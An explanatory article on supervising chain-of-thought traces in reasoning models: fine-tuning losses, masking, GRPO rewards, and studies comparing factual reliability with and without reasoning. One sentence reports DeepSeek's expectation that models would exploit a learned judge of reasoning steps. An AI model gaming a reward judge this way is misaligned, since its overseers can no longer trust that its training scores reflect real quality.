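# Supervising the chain of thought in reasoning models and its effect on factual reliability

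## What is a reasoning trace, and in what ways can it be supervised?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives a final answer. This intermediate text is the trace, which much of the literature calls a chain of thought. Traces vary widely in length. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, reports traces of fewer than 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for a question like 1 + 1, and an average of 8,793 tokens for a set of competition math problems.

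*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) represents the output of a reasoning model as a pair, y = (r, a), where r is the trace and a is the answer to a question x. Special tags usually mark where r begins and ends. The model produces r and a in the same way, one token at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing among the likely ones. The trace is therefore generated text, which may not record how the model arrived at its answer and may contain false statements.

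Reasoning models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a vast amount of ordinary text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to reproduce chosen example texts token by token. This is called distillation when another model, the teacher, wrote the examples for the model being trained, the student. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and a reward makes the tokens of some attempts more probable and those of others less probable. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) describes fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant method for training today's reasoning models. Developers must decide how to treat the trace at each stage.

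### One question, four traces

Suppose a model attempts the question "Which country won the first men's football World Cup?" four times. The correct answer is Uruguay, which beat Argentina in the 1930 final.

| | Trace | Answer | True statements in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Uruguay hosted the 1930 tournament. Uruguay beat Argentina in the final. | Uruguay | 2 of 2 |
| B | Brazil hosted the 1930 tournament. Uruguay beat Argentina in the final. | Uruguay | 1 of 2 |
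| C | Brazil hosted the 1930 tournament. No, that is wrong: Uruguay hosted it, and won. | Uruguay | 1 of 2 |
| D | Uruguay hosted the 1930 tournament. Uruguay met Argentina in the final. | Argentina | 2 of 2 |

Answer factuality is the share of final answers that are true, here three of four. Trace factuality is the share of individual statements in the traces that are true, here six of eight. The count for C depends on a convention, since a scorer could reasonably leave out a statement that is withdrawn within the trace. Neither measure can substitute for the other, because B's answer is right despite a false statement in its trace, and D's answer is wrong even though both statements in its trace are true.

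A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or lacks support in the specified source. By that definition, B contains a hallucination even though its answer is right. When the task supplies a document, a true statement from outside that document may still count as unsupported, according to *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

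Faithfulness is a separate property again. A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the answer. Even A could fail this test, if the model would have answered "Uruguay" whatever it had written beforehand. B looks suspicious in this respect, because its answer survives a wrong host country, but reading the trace cannot settle the matter. An experimenter has to change the trace, for instance by swapping the host, and see whether the answer changes with it. (Some authors also use "faithfulness" for agreement with a source document. Here it refers only to the relation between trace and answer.)

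A model abstains when it answers "I don't know", and a test of factual knowledge needs a rule for scoring abstentions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one indisputable answer each. Its grader marks every response correct, incorrect or not attempted. The older TriviaQA (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) has 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts, and is now so easy that it no longer separates the best models.

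Counting abstentions can considerably change how models compare. In Wei and colleagues' results, GPT-4o attempted 99% of the SimpleQA questions, answering 38.2% of all questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 28.9% correctly, but it left 35% unattempted, so it answered only 36.1% incorrectly. Which model is more reliable depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. To account for this, Wei and colleagues suggest deducting p points for each wrong answer. With p = 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are correct.

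Grading prompts also differ in how they treat hedged answers. Under the prompt of *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the benchmark, a response that expresses doubt but commits to the right answer counts as correct, while one that lists several candidates without choosing counts as not attempted. The original prompt marked a response incorrect if any part of it contradicted the reference answer, even with a hedge. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) applied that original prompt to both SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Abstention rates from different papers are comparable only where the grading rules match. Both benchmarks also grade only the answer, so A, B and C would all receive the same mark. Measuring trace factuality requires checking each statement in the trace.

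### Fine-tuning: which texts and tokens enter the sum

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a question x and a target text y of N tokens. At each position the training program looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, write out the standard loss, with y covering both the trace and the final answer. For one example it is

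L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, N.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce L, averaged over all the examples. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the tokens the model considered unlikely influence training most. The formula has no term for truth, so if trace B is in the training set, training makes "Brazil" more probable in that position, as it would any other target. The answer gets no special weight either. The mathematics examples in DeepSeek's fine-tuning data average 6,094 tokens each, and the final result takes up only a handful of them, so nearly all the terms in the sum come from the text before it.

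Several strategies that sound quite different turn out to be small changes to this sum. Give each token a weight m that is either 0 or 1:

L = − Σₜ mₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Answer filtering, also known as rejection sampling, removes every text whose final answer is wrong, which is equivalent to setting m to 0 throughout that text. In the example, it removes D and keeps A, B and C. A developer could instead filter on whether the statements are true, which would keep A and D. The first filter lets through the false "Brazil", and the second lets through the false "Argentina". Using both would keep only A.

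Answer-only fine-tuning shortens y by leaving out the trace. The training text is just the question and "Uruguay", so the model learns p(a | x), the probability of the answer given only the question. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training with and without traces. Mellum2's developers trained two variants from the same checkpoint and data mixture. For the variant that answers directly, they discarded any reasoning in the source data. For the "thinking" variant, they excluded conversations without a trace and computed the loss on the last answer and its trace.

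Loss masking leaves the text unchanged and sets m to 0 for selected tokens. The model still reads those tokens as context for what follows, but it is not trained to write them. Developers routinely mask the user's question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to respond to prompts, and that loss on the prompts themselves can lead it to memorise them. Masking can also be applied to only part of a trace. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems in which a wrong first attempt is followed by a critique and a correction. They masked the wrong attempt and kept the loss on the critique and the revision, so that the models would learn to correct errors without learning to make them. In the football question, this would mean masking the first sentence of C and training on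 its second.

A mask can also cover the whole trace. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene or abstain, one method keeps the model's own reasoning in the text but computes the loss only on the final decision. This resembles answer-only fine-tuning, but the model learns p(a | x, r), the probability of the answer given the question and the trace. With trace B, it would learn to write "Uruguay" after reading that Brazil hosted the tournament. The method also filters by answer, using only traces that the base model wrote before any supervision and that led to the correct decision.

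### Reinforcement learning: what each rollout receives

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training texts. Each complete sampled attempt, consisting of a trace and an answer, is called a rollout. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, and in the simplest version it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Many reasoning models learn through GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper on mathematics. For each question the model writes a group of rollouts, 16 of them in the case of DeepSeek-R1. Each receives a reward r, and the program converts it into an advantage:

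A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Every token of the rollout then receives this same number. The update makes the rollout's tokens more probable if the number is positive and less probable if it is negative. To keep updates small, training limits how much any one update can gain from changing the probabilities and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

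Suppose the four football traces form one group. Their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. A, B and C each get an advantage of +0.58, and D gets −1.73. (In the formula, A is the advantage, not the trace.) Every token in a trace gets that trace's advantage, so "Brazil" in B gets +0.58, and the true statement in D that Uruguay hosted the tournament gets −1.73. The rarer right answers are in a group, the larger the advantage each of them gets. If all four answers had been right, every reward would equal the mean and the answers would provide no signal.

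One group is weak evidence of how training will turn out, since a real run involves many thousands of questions. Over time, false statements that tend to lead to wrong answers will accumulate negative advantages, but those that don't harm the answer will not be discouraged in this way.

For models that use tools, "every token" means every token the model wrote, in both the trace and the answer. When a search engine inserts a passage into a rollout, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that the passage must be masked out of the loss.

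Step rewards, or process supervision, attach a reward to individual statements in the trace. *DeepSeekMath* tried this on mathematics, and Li and Ng (2025) adapted it to facts in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. A language model compares each sentence of the trace with a reference text, such as a Wikipedia passage, and assigns 1 if the text supports the sentence, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither. The method adds the average of these scores to the answer reward before GRPO computes the advantage. It then gives each supported sentence a positive advantage and each contradicted sentence a negative one, regardless of the sign of the rollout's overall advantage.

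This gives total rewards of 2 for A and 1 for each of the other three traces. B and C get their point for the right answer, since their statements net to zero, while D gets its point for its statements despite a wrong answer. The advantages are +1.73 for A and −0.58 for B, C and D. The sentence rule keeps "Brazil hosted the 1930 tournament" at −0.58 and changes the true sentences in B, C and D to +0.58. If the answer is not one of the checked sentences, it keeps the rollout's own advantage, so in this group the update pushes down the right answers of B and C as hard as the wrong answer of D. Other rollouts would give different numbers, but the numbers always depend on how the reward weighs a true statement against a right answer.

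### Two meanings of "training on final answers only"

Authors use this phrase, or a similar one, for both answer-only fine-tuning and outcome rewards, which have nearly opposite effects on the trace.

Answer-only fine-tuning leaves the trace out of the training text, so no trace token enters the loss and any change to the model's reasoning is a side effect. With an outcome reward, the reward depends only on the answer, but the resulting advantage applies to the whole rollout, which is mostly trace. DeepSeek's report states that its reward depended on the correctness of the final prediction "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". This describes how the rollouts were graded, but the updates still changed the reasoning, and the model's traces grew steadily longer during training.

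*DeepSeekMath* writes the update for each of these methods as a weighted sum over tokens, where each weight sets how strongly to raise or lower the log-probability of that token. In ordinary fine-tuning the weight is 1. Under answer filtering it is 1 for texts with right answers and 0 for the rest, so texts with wrong answers don't affect the update. In GRPO the weight follows the advantage and can be negative, so a wrong answer lowers the probability of every token in the rollout. Filtered fine-tuning also usually uses a fixed collection of texts, while GRPO uses new attempts by the current model.

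The following table sets out what each strategy does with the four traces. "Up" means that training makes the tokens more probable.

| Strategy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on every trace | All tokens up | All up, "Brazil" included | All up, "Brazil" included | All up, "Argentina" included |
| Answer filtering | All up | All up, "Brazil" included | All up, "Brazil" included | Dropped |
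| Filtering on true statements | All up | Dropped | Dropped | All up, "Argentina" included |
| Answer filtering, false statements masked | All up | Second sentence and answer up | Correction and answer up | Dropped |
| Answer filtering, whole trace masked | "Uruguay" up, after reading A | "Uruguay" up, after reading B | "Uruguay" up, after reading C | Dropped |
| Answer-only fine-tuning on the reference answer | "Uruguay" up, no trace in the text | Same | Same | Same |
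| Outcome reward with GRPO | All tokens +0.58 | All +0.58, "Brazil" included | All +0.58, "Brazil" included | All −1.73, true statements included |
| Step reward of Li and Ng | All tokens +1.73 | "Brazil" sentence −0.58, second sentence +0.58, answer −0.58 | "Brazil" sentence −0.58, correction +0.58, answer −0.58 | Both sentences +0.58, answer −0.58 |

Most of these rules treat an honest "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Answer filtering drops it because it doesn't match the reference answer, and a reward of 1 or 0 gives it the same zero as the wrong answer "Argentina". A developer who wants a model to abstain has to deliberately include abstentions in the training data or give them a separate reward.

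### Where these methods came from

Answer filtering for traces goes back to *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted a model that reasons before answering but had very few written examples of reasoning to train it on. They showed a model about ten worked examples, had it write a trace and an answer for thousands of questions, and kept the traces that ended in the right answer, so nobody had to check the traces themselves. They fine-tuned the original model on those traces, used the improved model to write a new batch, and repeated the cycle until performance stopped rising. *STaR* explicitly assumes that traces leading to correct answers are better than traces that do not. It also notes that the filter approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0.

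In this loop, the model learned nothing from questions it kept getting wrong. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for a trace that led to it, and then removed the hint from the training text. This widened the range of training questions, but the resulting traces justify an answer the model had already been given. The filter in *Why2Speak* was designed to exclude such traces.

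On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge and simple reasoning, the method raised the accuracy of a 6-billion-parameter model to 72.5%. This was 12.5 percentage points higher than the same model fine-tuned only on answers, and close to the accuracy of a model 30 times larger. On sums of two numbers with up to five digits, the method reached 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for training without traces. The arithmetic test measures problem solving, while CommonsenseQA is closer to a test of factual knowledge, although choosing among five options is easier than recalling a fact unaided. Neither score measures whether the traces were true.

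DeepSeek combined filtering and reinforcement learning on a much larger scale in 2025. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to GRPO, with rewards for a correct answer and for placing the trace between the required tags. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, the company therefore began with a few thousand tidied-up traces, ran reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to generate a large fine-tuning set. It kept only responses with correct answers and discarded traces that mixed languages. Another round of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning followed. Both rounds of reinforcement learning rewarded traces for staying in one language, and the second added a safety reward that judged the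 reasoning as well as the answer for harmful content. Neither round rewarded the truth of individual statements, partly because DeepSeek found correct steps hard to define and judge, and expected models to exploit any model trained to judge them.

The company also used the fine-tuning set, about 800,000 examples, to distil R1 into smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families. These student models received supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly with reinforcement learning. This comparison on mathematics problems helped make distillation on filtered traces a standard method.

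The data is also mostly mathematics and programming, which account for 395,285 and 211,129 of the 804,745 examples, or about three quarters together. Factual questions belong to a general category of 177,812 examples that also includes creative writing and role-play. DeepSeek took part of this category from the fine-tuning data of an earlier model that did not produce long traces.

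## Are reasoning models less factual than the models they were built from?

Early company reports conflicted. DeepSeek reported that R1 improved on SimpleQA, while OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (May 2025), Zijun Yao, Yantao Liu and colleagues tried to explain the discrepancy. They paired twelve released reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts and tested each pair on SimpleQA and TriviaQA without giving the models any documents, so both tests measured recall of facts rather than problem solving.

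The table groups the pairs by training recipe. Some reasoning models are compared with base models, which have had only pretraining, and others with chat models, which have also learned to follow instructions. The figures are the percentages of answers that the language model Qwen3-32B graded as correct against reference answers.

| Recipe | Counterpart (type as listed) | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
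|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-9B (chat) | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-32B (base) | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B (base) | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
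| | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B (base) | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation alone | Qwen2.5-14B (base) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B (base) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B (base) | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
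| | Qwen3-14B (base) | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models with the full recipe improved on both tests. All three models trained by reinforcement learning alone got worse on TriviaQA, and MiMo-7B lost two thirds of its correct answers. Among the distilled models, the average of the two scores fell in every pair. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 35.2 to 25.6, while Qwen3-14B dropped only from 34.2 to 33.8. The 32-billion-parameter student's large gain in mathematics on the AIME came with a small loss in factual recall, averaging 1.7 points across the two tests.

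Some of these changes are too small to be strong evidence. A 0.6-point difference on SimpleQA, for instance, is about 26 questions. The scores also count only correct answers, so a drop may come from more abstentions or missing answers rather than more hallucination.

### Loops, mismatches and misplaced confidence

Yao and colleagues examined incorrect outputs and described two failure patterns. In flaw repetition, the model rewords its attempts but keeps relying on the same faulty idea, sometimes until it runs out of room to answer. DeepMath-Zero, for example, kept repeating a false line of dialogue from the television series *House of the Dragon* and never gave a valid answer. In think-answer mismatch, the answer contradicts the trace. Asked who founded the band Red Hot Peppers, a distilled Qwen model hesitantly settled on Freddie Keppard, the reference answer, in its trace, but gave Fred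 Hager as its final answer.

A language model searched for these patterns in the errors of one model per recipe. On SimpleQA, it found flaw repetition in 5.6% of errors for GLM-4-Z1-32B (full recipe), 9.7% for a distilled Qwen model and 17.8% for DeepMath-Zero. On TriviaQA, the distilled model had the highest rate, 17.9%. Mismatches were rarer, at 1.0% to 4.6%, so even for DeepMath-Zero, more than three quarters of the errors showed neither pattern. Loops that end without an answer may explain part of the large drop for MiMo-7B, but the analysis did not include that model.

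The researchers also measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times, took the most common answer a, and defined confidence as

P(a) = (number of replies that give a) / 10.

If a model is well calibrated, answers it gives eight times out of ten are right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, but rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, from 0.112 to 0.127 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B.

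Yao and colleagues conclude that the incomplete recipes damage calibration and that this damage usually accompanies hallucination. But the link looks weak in their data. Qwen3-14B had the largest increase in calibration error even though its TriviaQA accuracy went up, while DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points of accuracy with a smaller increase in calibration error. The paper also reports a test of whether a model's internal activations predict correctness, but nine of the ten scores are identical to the TriviaQA accuracies in the table above, so it is hard to treat them as separate evidence.

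The results do not fit the explanation that training makes models forget facts by changing their parameters too much. In that case, the models that changed most should have lost the most. On average, the parameters of GLM-4-Z1-32B moved nearly 300 times as far as those of DeepMath-Zero, yet GLM-4-Z1-32B improved.

### Six pairs in which hallucination increased

Li and Ng, also in May 2025, came to a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and four smaller chat models with students distilled from R1. They used three tests:

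- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat common human falsehoods. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 predicts whether each answer is truthful.
- The question-answering part of HaluEval has 10,000 questions, each with two candidate answers. The model must pick the correct one.
- HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese, with GPT-4 as the grader.

The reasoning models hallucinated more in all six pairs. The table shows three of these pairs, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which Li and Ng tested but did not include among the six. The figures are percentages of truthful or correct answers.

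| Pair | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

The HaluEval scores need some caution because guessing between two answers would give about 50%, so a score of 11.6% cannot come from ignorance alone. Either the model systematically preferred the false answer or many of its replies were unusable. Unusable replies are plausible because the prompt required the final answer alone between special tags. The two chat models also scored below 50%. The OpenAI models moved in the opposite direction on all three tests.

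Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval cases that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not. The most common cause was a wrong step in the trace. The second most common was an answer that didn't fit a correct trace, which resembles think-answer mismatch. In other cases the trace contained the right reasoning but continued past it to a wrong answer. This sample shows how R1 fails, but it leaves out questions that R1 answered correctly and V3 did not. Li and Ng suspect that rewarding only the final answer causes these failures, and support this with a theoretical argument.

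The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that distilled models do worse, and four of Li and Ng's six pairs involve distilled models. Hu and colleagues say the remaining dispute is over models trained with the complete recipe. Li and Ng's evidence on those models comes from only two pairs, those of R1 and QwQ-32B.

### How R1 can be both better and worse

Both studies compare V3 and R1 but get opposite results, likely in part because they use different tasks. In SimpleQA and TriviaQA, the answer is a particular name, date or place, and a trace gives the model several chances to recall it. TruthfulQA and HaluEval test whether the model accepts a plausible falsehood, and a long trace also gives it more chances to reason its way to the wrong answer. R1 could be better than V3 at recalling facts but worse at rejecting plausible errors.

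The scoring rules differ too. In the SimpleQA and TriviaQA results, "I don't know" lowers accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the hallucination rate is the share of untruthful answers, so "I don't know" doesn't necessarily raise it. If R1 attempts more questions than V3, it could score better on the first two tests and worse on TruthfulQA without any difference in factual knowledge. Neither study reports the abstention rates needed to test this explanation. Grading is also harder on TruthfulQA, where the grader predicts whether a free-form answer is truthful instead of comparing it with a reference.

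Prompts may also contribute. Yao and colleagues showed the models three worked examples. In the prompts they publish, Li and Ng tell ordinary chat models to write out their reasoning before answering. They may therefore be comparing two models that both write traces, only one of which has had reasoning training.

### Several causes change at once

Neither study can show which part of the training made the difference, because the models came from different companies, which used different data, rewards and amounts of training. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a stricter study would have to control the training data, the number of updates and the other training settings, which would take a lot of computation.

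Even the best-known pair, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, has not been compared from the right starting point. DeepSeek built R1 from the base version of V3, but both studies compared it with the chat version, which was built from the same base with its own further training. Yao and colleagues chose the chat version because the base version was too expensive to run and not available through an online service.

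The recipes also differ in what the reasoning models are compared with. Three of the four successful pairs in their table use a chat model or the same model with thinking off, while all eight pairs in the other two groups use models listed as base models. Part of the full recipe's apparent advantage could therefore come from the choice of counterpart. The main evidence against this is the GLM-4-32B pair, in which the reasoning model still improved on a base model.

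The subject matter of the training data might also explain the losses from distillation, without any special role for the reasoning traces. DeepSeek's distilled students learned mostly from mathematics and programming examples, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which fine-tuning on mathematics made models worse at general tasks.

The effect of data is easier to see in reinforcement learning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used it to improve direct recall of facts, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49.4% to 59.9% on TriviaQA. DeepMath-Zero, trained from the same model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, fell from 54.5% to 34.4%. The different starting scores show that the two test set-ups were not identical, but a 10-point gain and a 20-point drop make it hard to attribute the loss to reinforcement learning itself. The gain in *Beyond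 Reasoning* did not extend to SimpleQA, where the score fell from 4.2% to 3.9%.

### The same model with and without a trace

Some newer models can answer with or without a trace, which allows a cleaner comparison because the parameters stay the same. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, ran five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA in both modes. They turned thinking off by filling in an empty trace, so the model went straight to its answer. The first two columns of figures below are sums of their categories.

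| Qwen3 size | Correct without trace | Correct with trace | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 24.7% | 31.6% | 12.3% | 5.4% |
| 4B | 39.8% | 46.1% | 12.2% | 5.8% |
| 8B | 52.2% | 56.4% | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| 14B | 59.1% | 62.8% | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| 32B | 61.2% | 65.1% | 10.2% | 6.3% |

Writing a trace helped at every model size, but the 8-billion-parameter model lost about one in seven of the answers it got right without one. Some of these losses may not be due to the trace, since answers can change between any two runs. Wang and colleagues often found expressions of doubt, such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure", in the traces for the lost answers. They suggest that when a model is unsure of a fact, further thinking adds no evidence and can lead it to confuse one person or thing with another.

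These results complicate the division by training recipe, because the Qwen3 models below 32 billion parameters, which Yao and colleagues say are distilled, also gained from thinking. Yao and colleagues' own 32B comparison was also between thinking and non-thinking modes, and gave almost the same scores. But comparing modes cannot show whether reasoning training damaged a model's factual knowledge, because both modes use the parameters that the training produced.

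Whether reasoning increases or reduces errors can also depend on the task. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on questions about simulated worlds, where the correct answer is known. With thinking on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made fewer errors about what was directly observable (1.1% instead of 2.8%) but more errors about causes and effects (24.0% instead of 19.7%). Claude Opus 4.6's observational errors likewise fell from 3.7% to 1.7%, while its causal errors rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. The suggested explanation is that a model can answer an observational question by reading carefully, but has to imagine what happens next to answer a causal one, which leaves room for invented details. These questions test reasoning about a supplied situation rather than recall of facts.

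*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that thinking helps Qwen3 models judge whether a text contains hallucinations. With thinking on, they located and corrected false passages more accurately in one set of cases. In another set, they caught more hallucinations and gave fewer "uncertain" verdicts. Giving a definite verdict more often is useful if the verdict is right, but less desirable when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

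Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, tested that situation with questions about more than 60,000 invented terms and names, for which the right response is to abstain. When asked what an invented term meant, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B supplied information 67% of the time, compared with 9% for Qwen3-8B. They conclude that reasoning models abstain less, but they did not test matched pairs. Gemma 3 12B, which they do not class as a reasoning model, supplied information 87% of the time. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, raising reasoning effort from low to medium reduced the rate from 55% to 41%. This figure covers only replies that reached a final answer, and at medium effort the traces tended to run past the token limit.

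### A stricter test, and why 58 sources did not pass it

The October 2026 survey by Yu and colleagues sets out what it would take to show that better reasoning comes at the expense of factual accuracy. Researchers would make one specified change and compare the result with a control. Let ΔR be the resulting change in reasoning ability and ΔF the change in factual reliability, both on scales where higher is better. Before the experiment, the researchers choose margins δR and δF, the smallest gain and loss that they would consider meaningful. The change has a joint adverse effect if

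ΔR > δR and ΔF < −δF.

The full range of uncertainty for each change must also lie beyond its margin. Suppose both margins are 2 points, and a new training method raises mathematics accuracy by 7 to 13 points. The method meets the test if it lowers factual accuracy by 3 to 5 points, but not if the loss is 1 to 7 points, even though the best estimate is a loss of 4 points in both cases.

A comparison of thinking on and off has to use the same model and keep all other settings the same. A training experiment has to start from one base model and vary only the training choice under study. Both need the same questions and graders throughout. A longer trace counts as better reasoning only if the model solves more problems.

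Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources, 34 from their own collection and 24 from further searches. None met the test, and none would have met it even without the requirements on margins and statistical uncertainty. The twelve-pair comparison failed because data, rewards and training methods changed together, and because it had no separate measure of reasoning. In Li and Ng's paper, Yu and colleagues assessed the experiments that used Li and Ng's own training method, which combine training in reasoning with training in factuality. A comparison of Qwen3's two modes kept the model fixed, but it also lacked a separate measure of reasoning, and the model's overall factual accuracy rose.

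Measuring one model before and after training can come much closer to this standard. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA. Its score on the MATH benchmark rose from 80.9% to 83.9% with one prompt and stayed at 80.4% with another. The researchers were testing the reverse question, whether factual training harms reasoning, and found no sign that it does.

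The survey's result does not show that reasoning training is harmless. A source can fail the test because its experiments never measured reasoning and factuality together, or because they changed several things at once. Neither kind of failure is evidence against a trade-off. The test is also narrower than the question of whether reasoning models are less factual. For example, a training run that teaches a model to repeat itself might make it less accurate about facts without improving its reasoning, and the training method would then fail the test despite the damage.

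## How does what a trace says affect the answer?

A model has the same stored knowledge whether reasoning is on or off, so comparing the two modes can show what the trace contributes. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used this comparison to ask why a trace should help with a question like "Who is the author of [X]?", which has no steps to work through. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B without web search on two sets of factual recall questions, the 1,000 in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which inserts names into fixed question templates.

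### Answers that appear only with a trace

The researchers sampled 100 answers per question in each mode and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n samples are correct, the estimate for that question is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. A question with 5 correct answers out of 100 has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@10 of 42%. Averaged over all questions, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Larger values of k show whether the model can produce the right answer at all, even if it rarely does.

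Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gain often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. Breaking complex questions into steps explains little of this gain. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one fact, and those labelled as multi-step or requiring reasoning did not clearly gain more than the others, though there were too few to compare precisely.

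A higher pass@100 could also come from more varied guessing. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found evidence against this in a study of 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally preceded it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which reversed the direction of the original statement. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, compared with 5–20% of those not stored. Repeated answers to the same question also became more consistently correct, which more varied guessing would not produce.

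Thinking helped most with obscure facts. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages in the sample and by 11.3 points for the most-visited fifth. The two papers share two authors, so they are not fully independent, but they used different questions and measures.

### Extra computation

Each token a model writes takes another pass through the network, and later passes can use the results of earlier ones. A trace might therefore help simply by being long. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini-2.5-Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. Compared with no reasoning, the filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

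The model might perform better in reasoning mode, whatever the trace contains, because of how it was trained. To check this, the researchers tried a single "Let me think." in the same mode. This consistently did worse than repeating the phrase, so the length of the trace itself contributed to the better performance.

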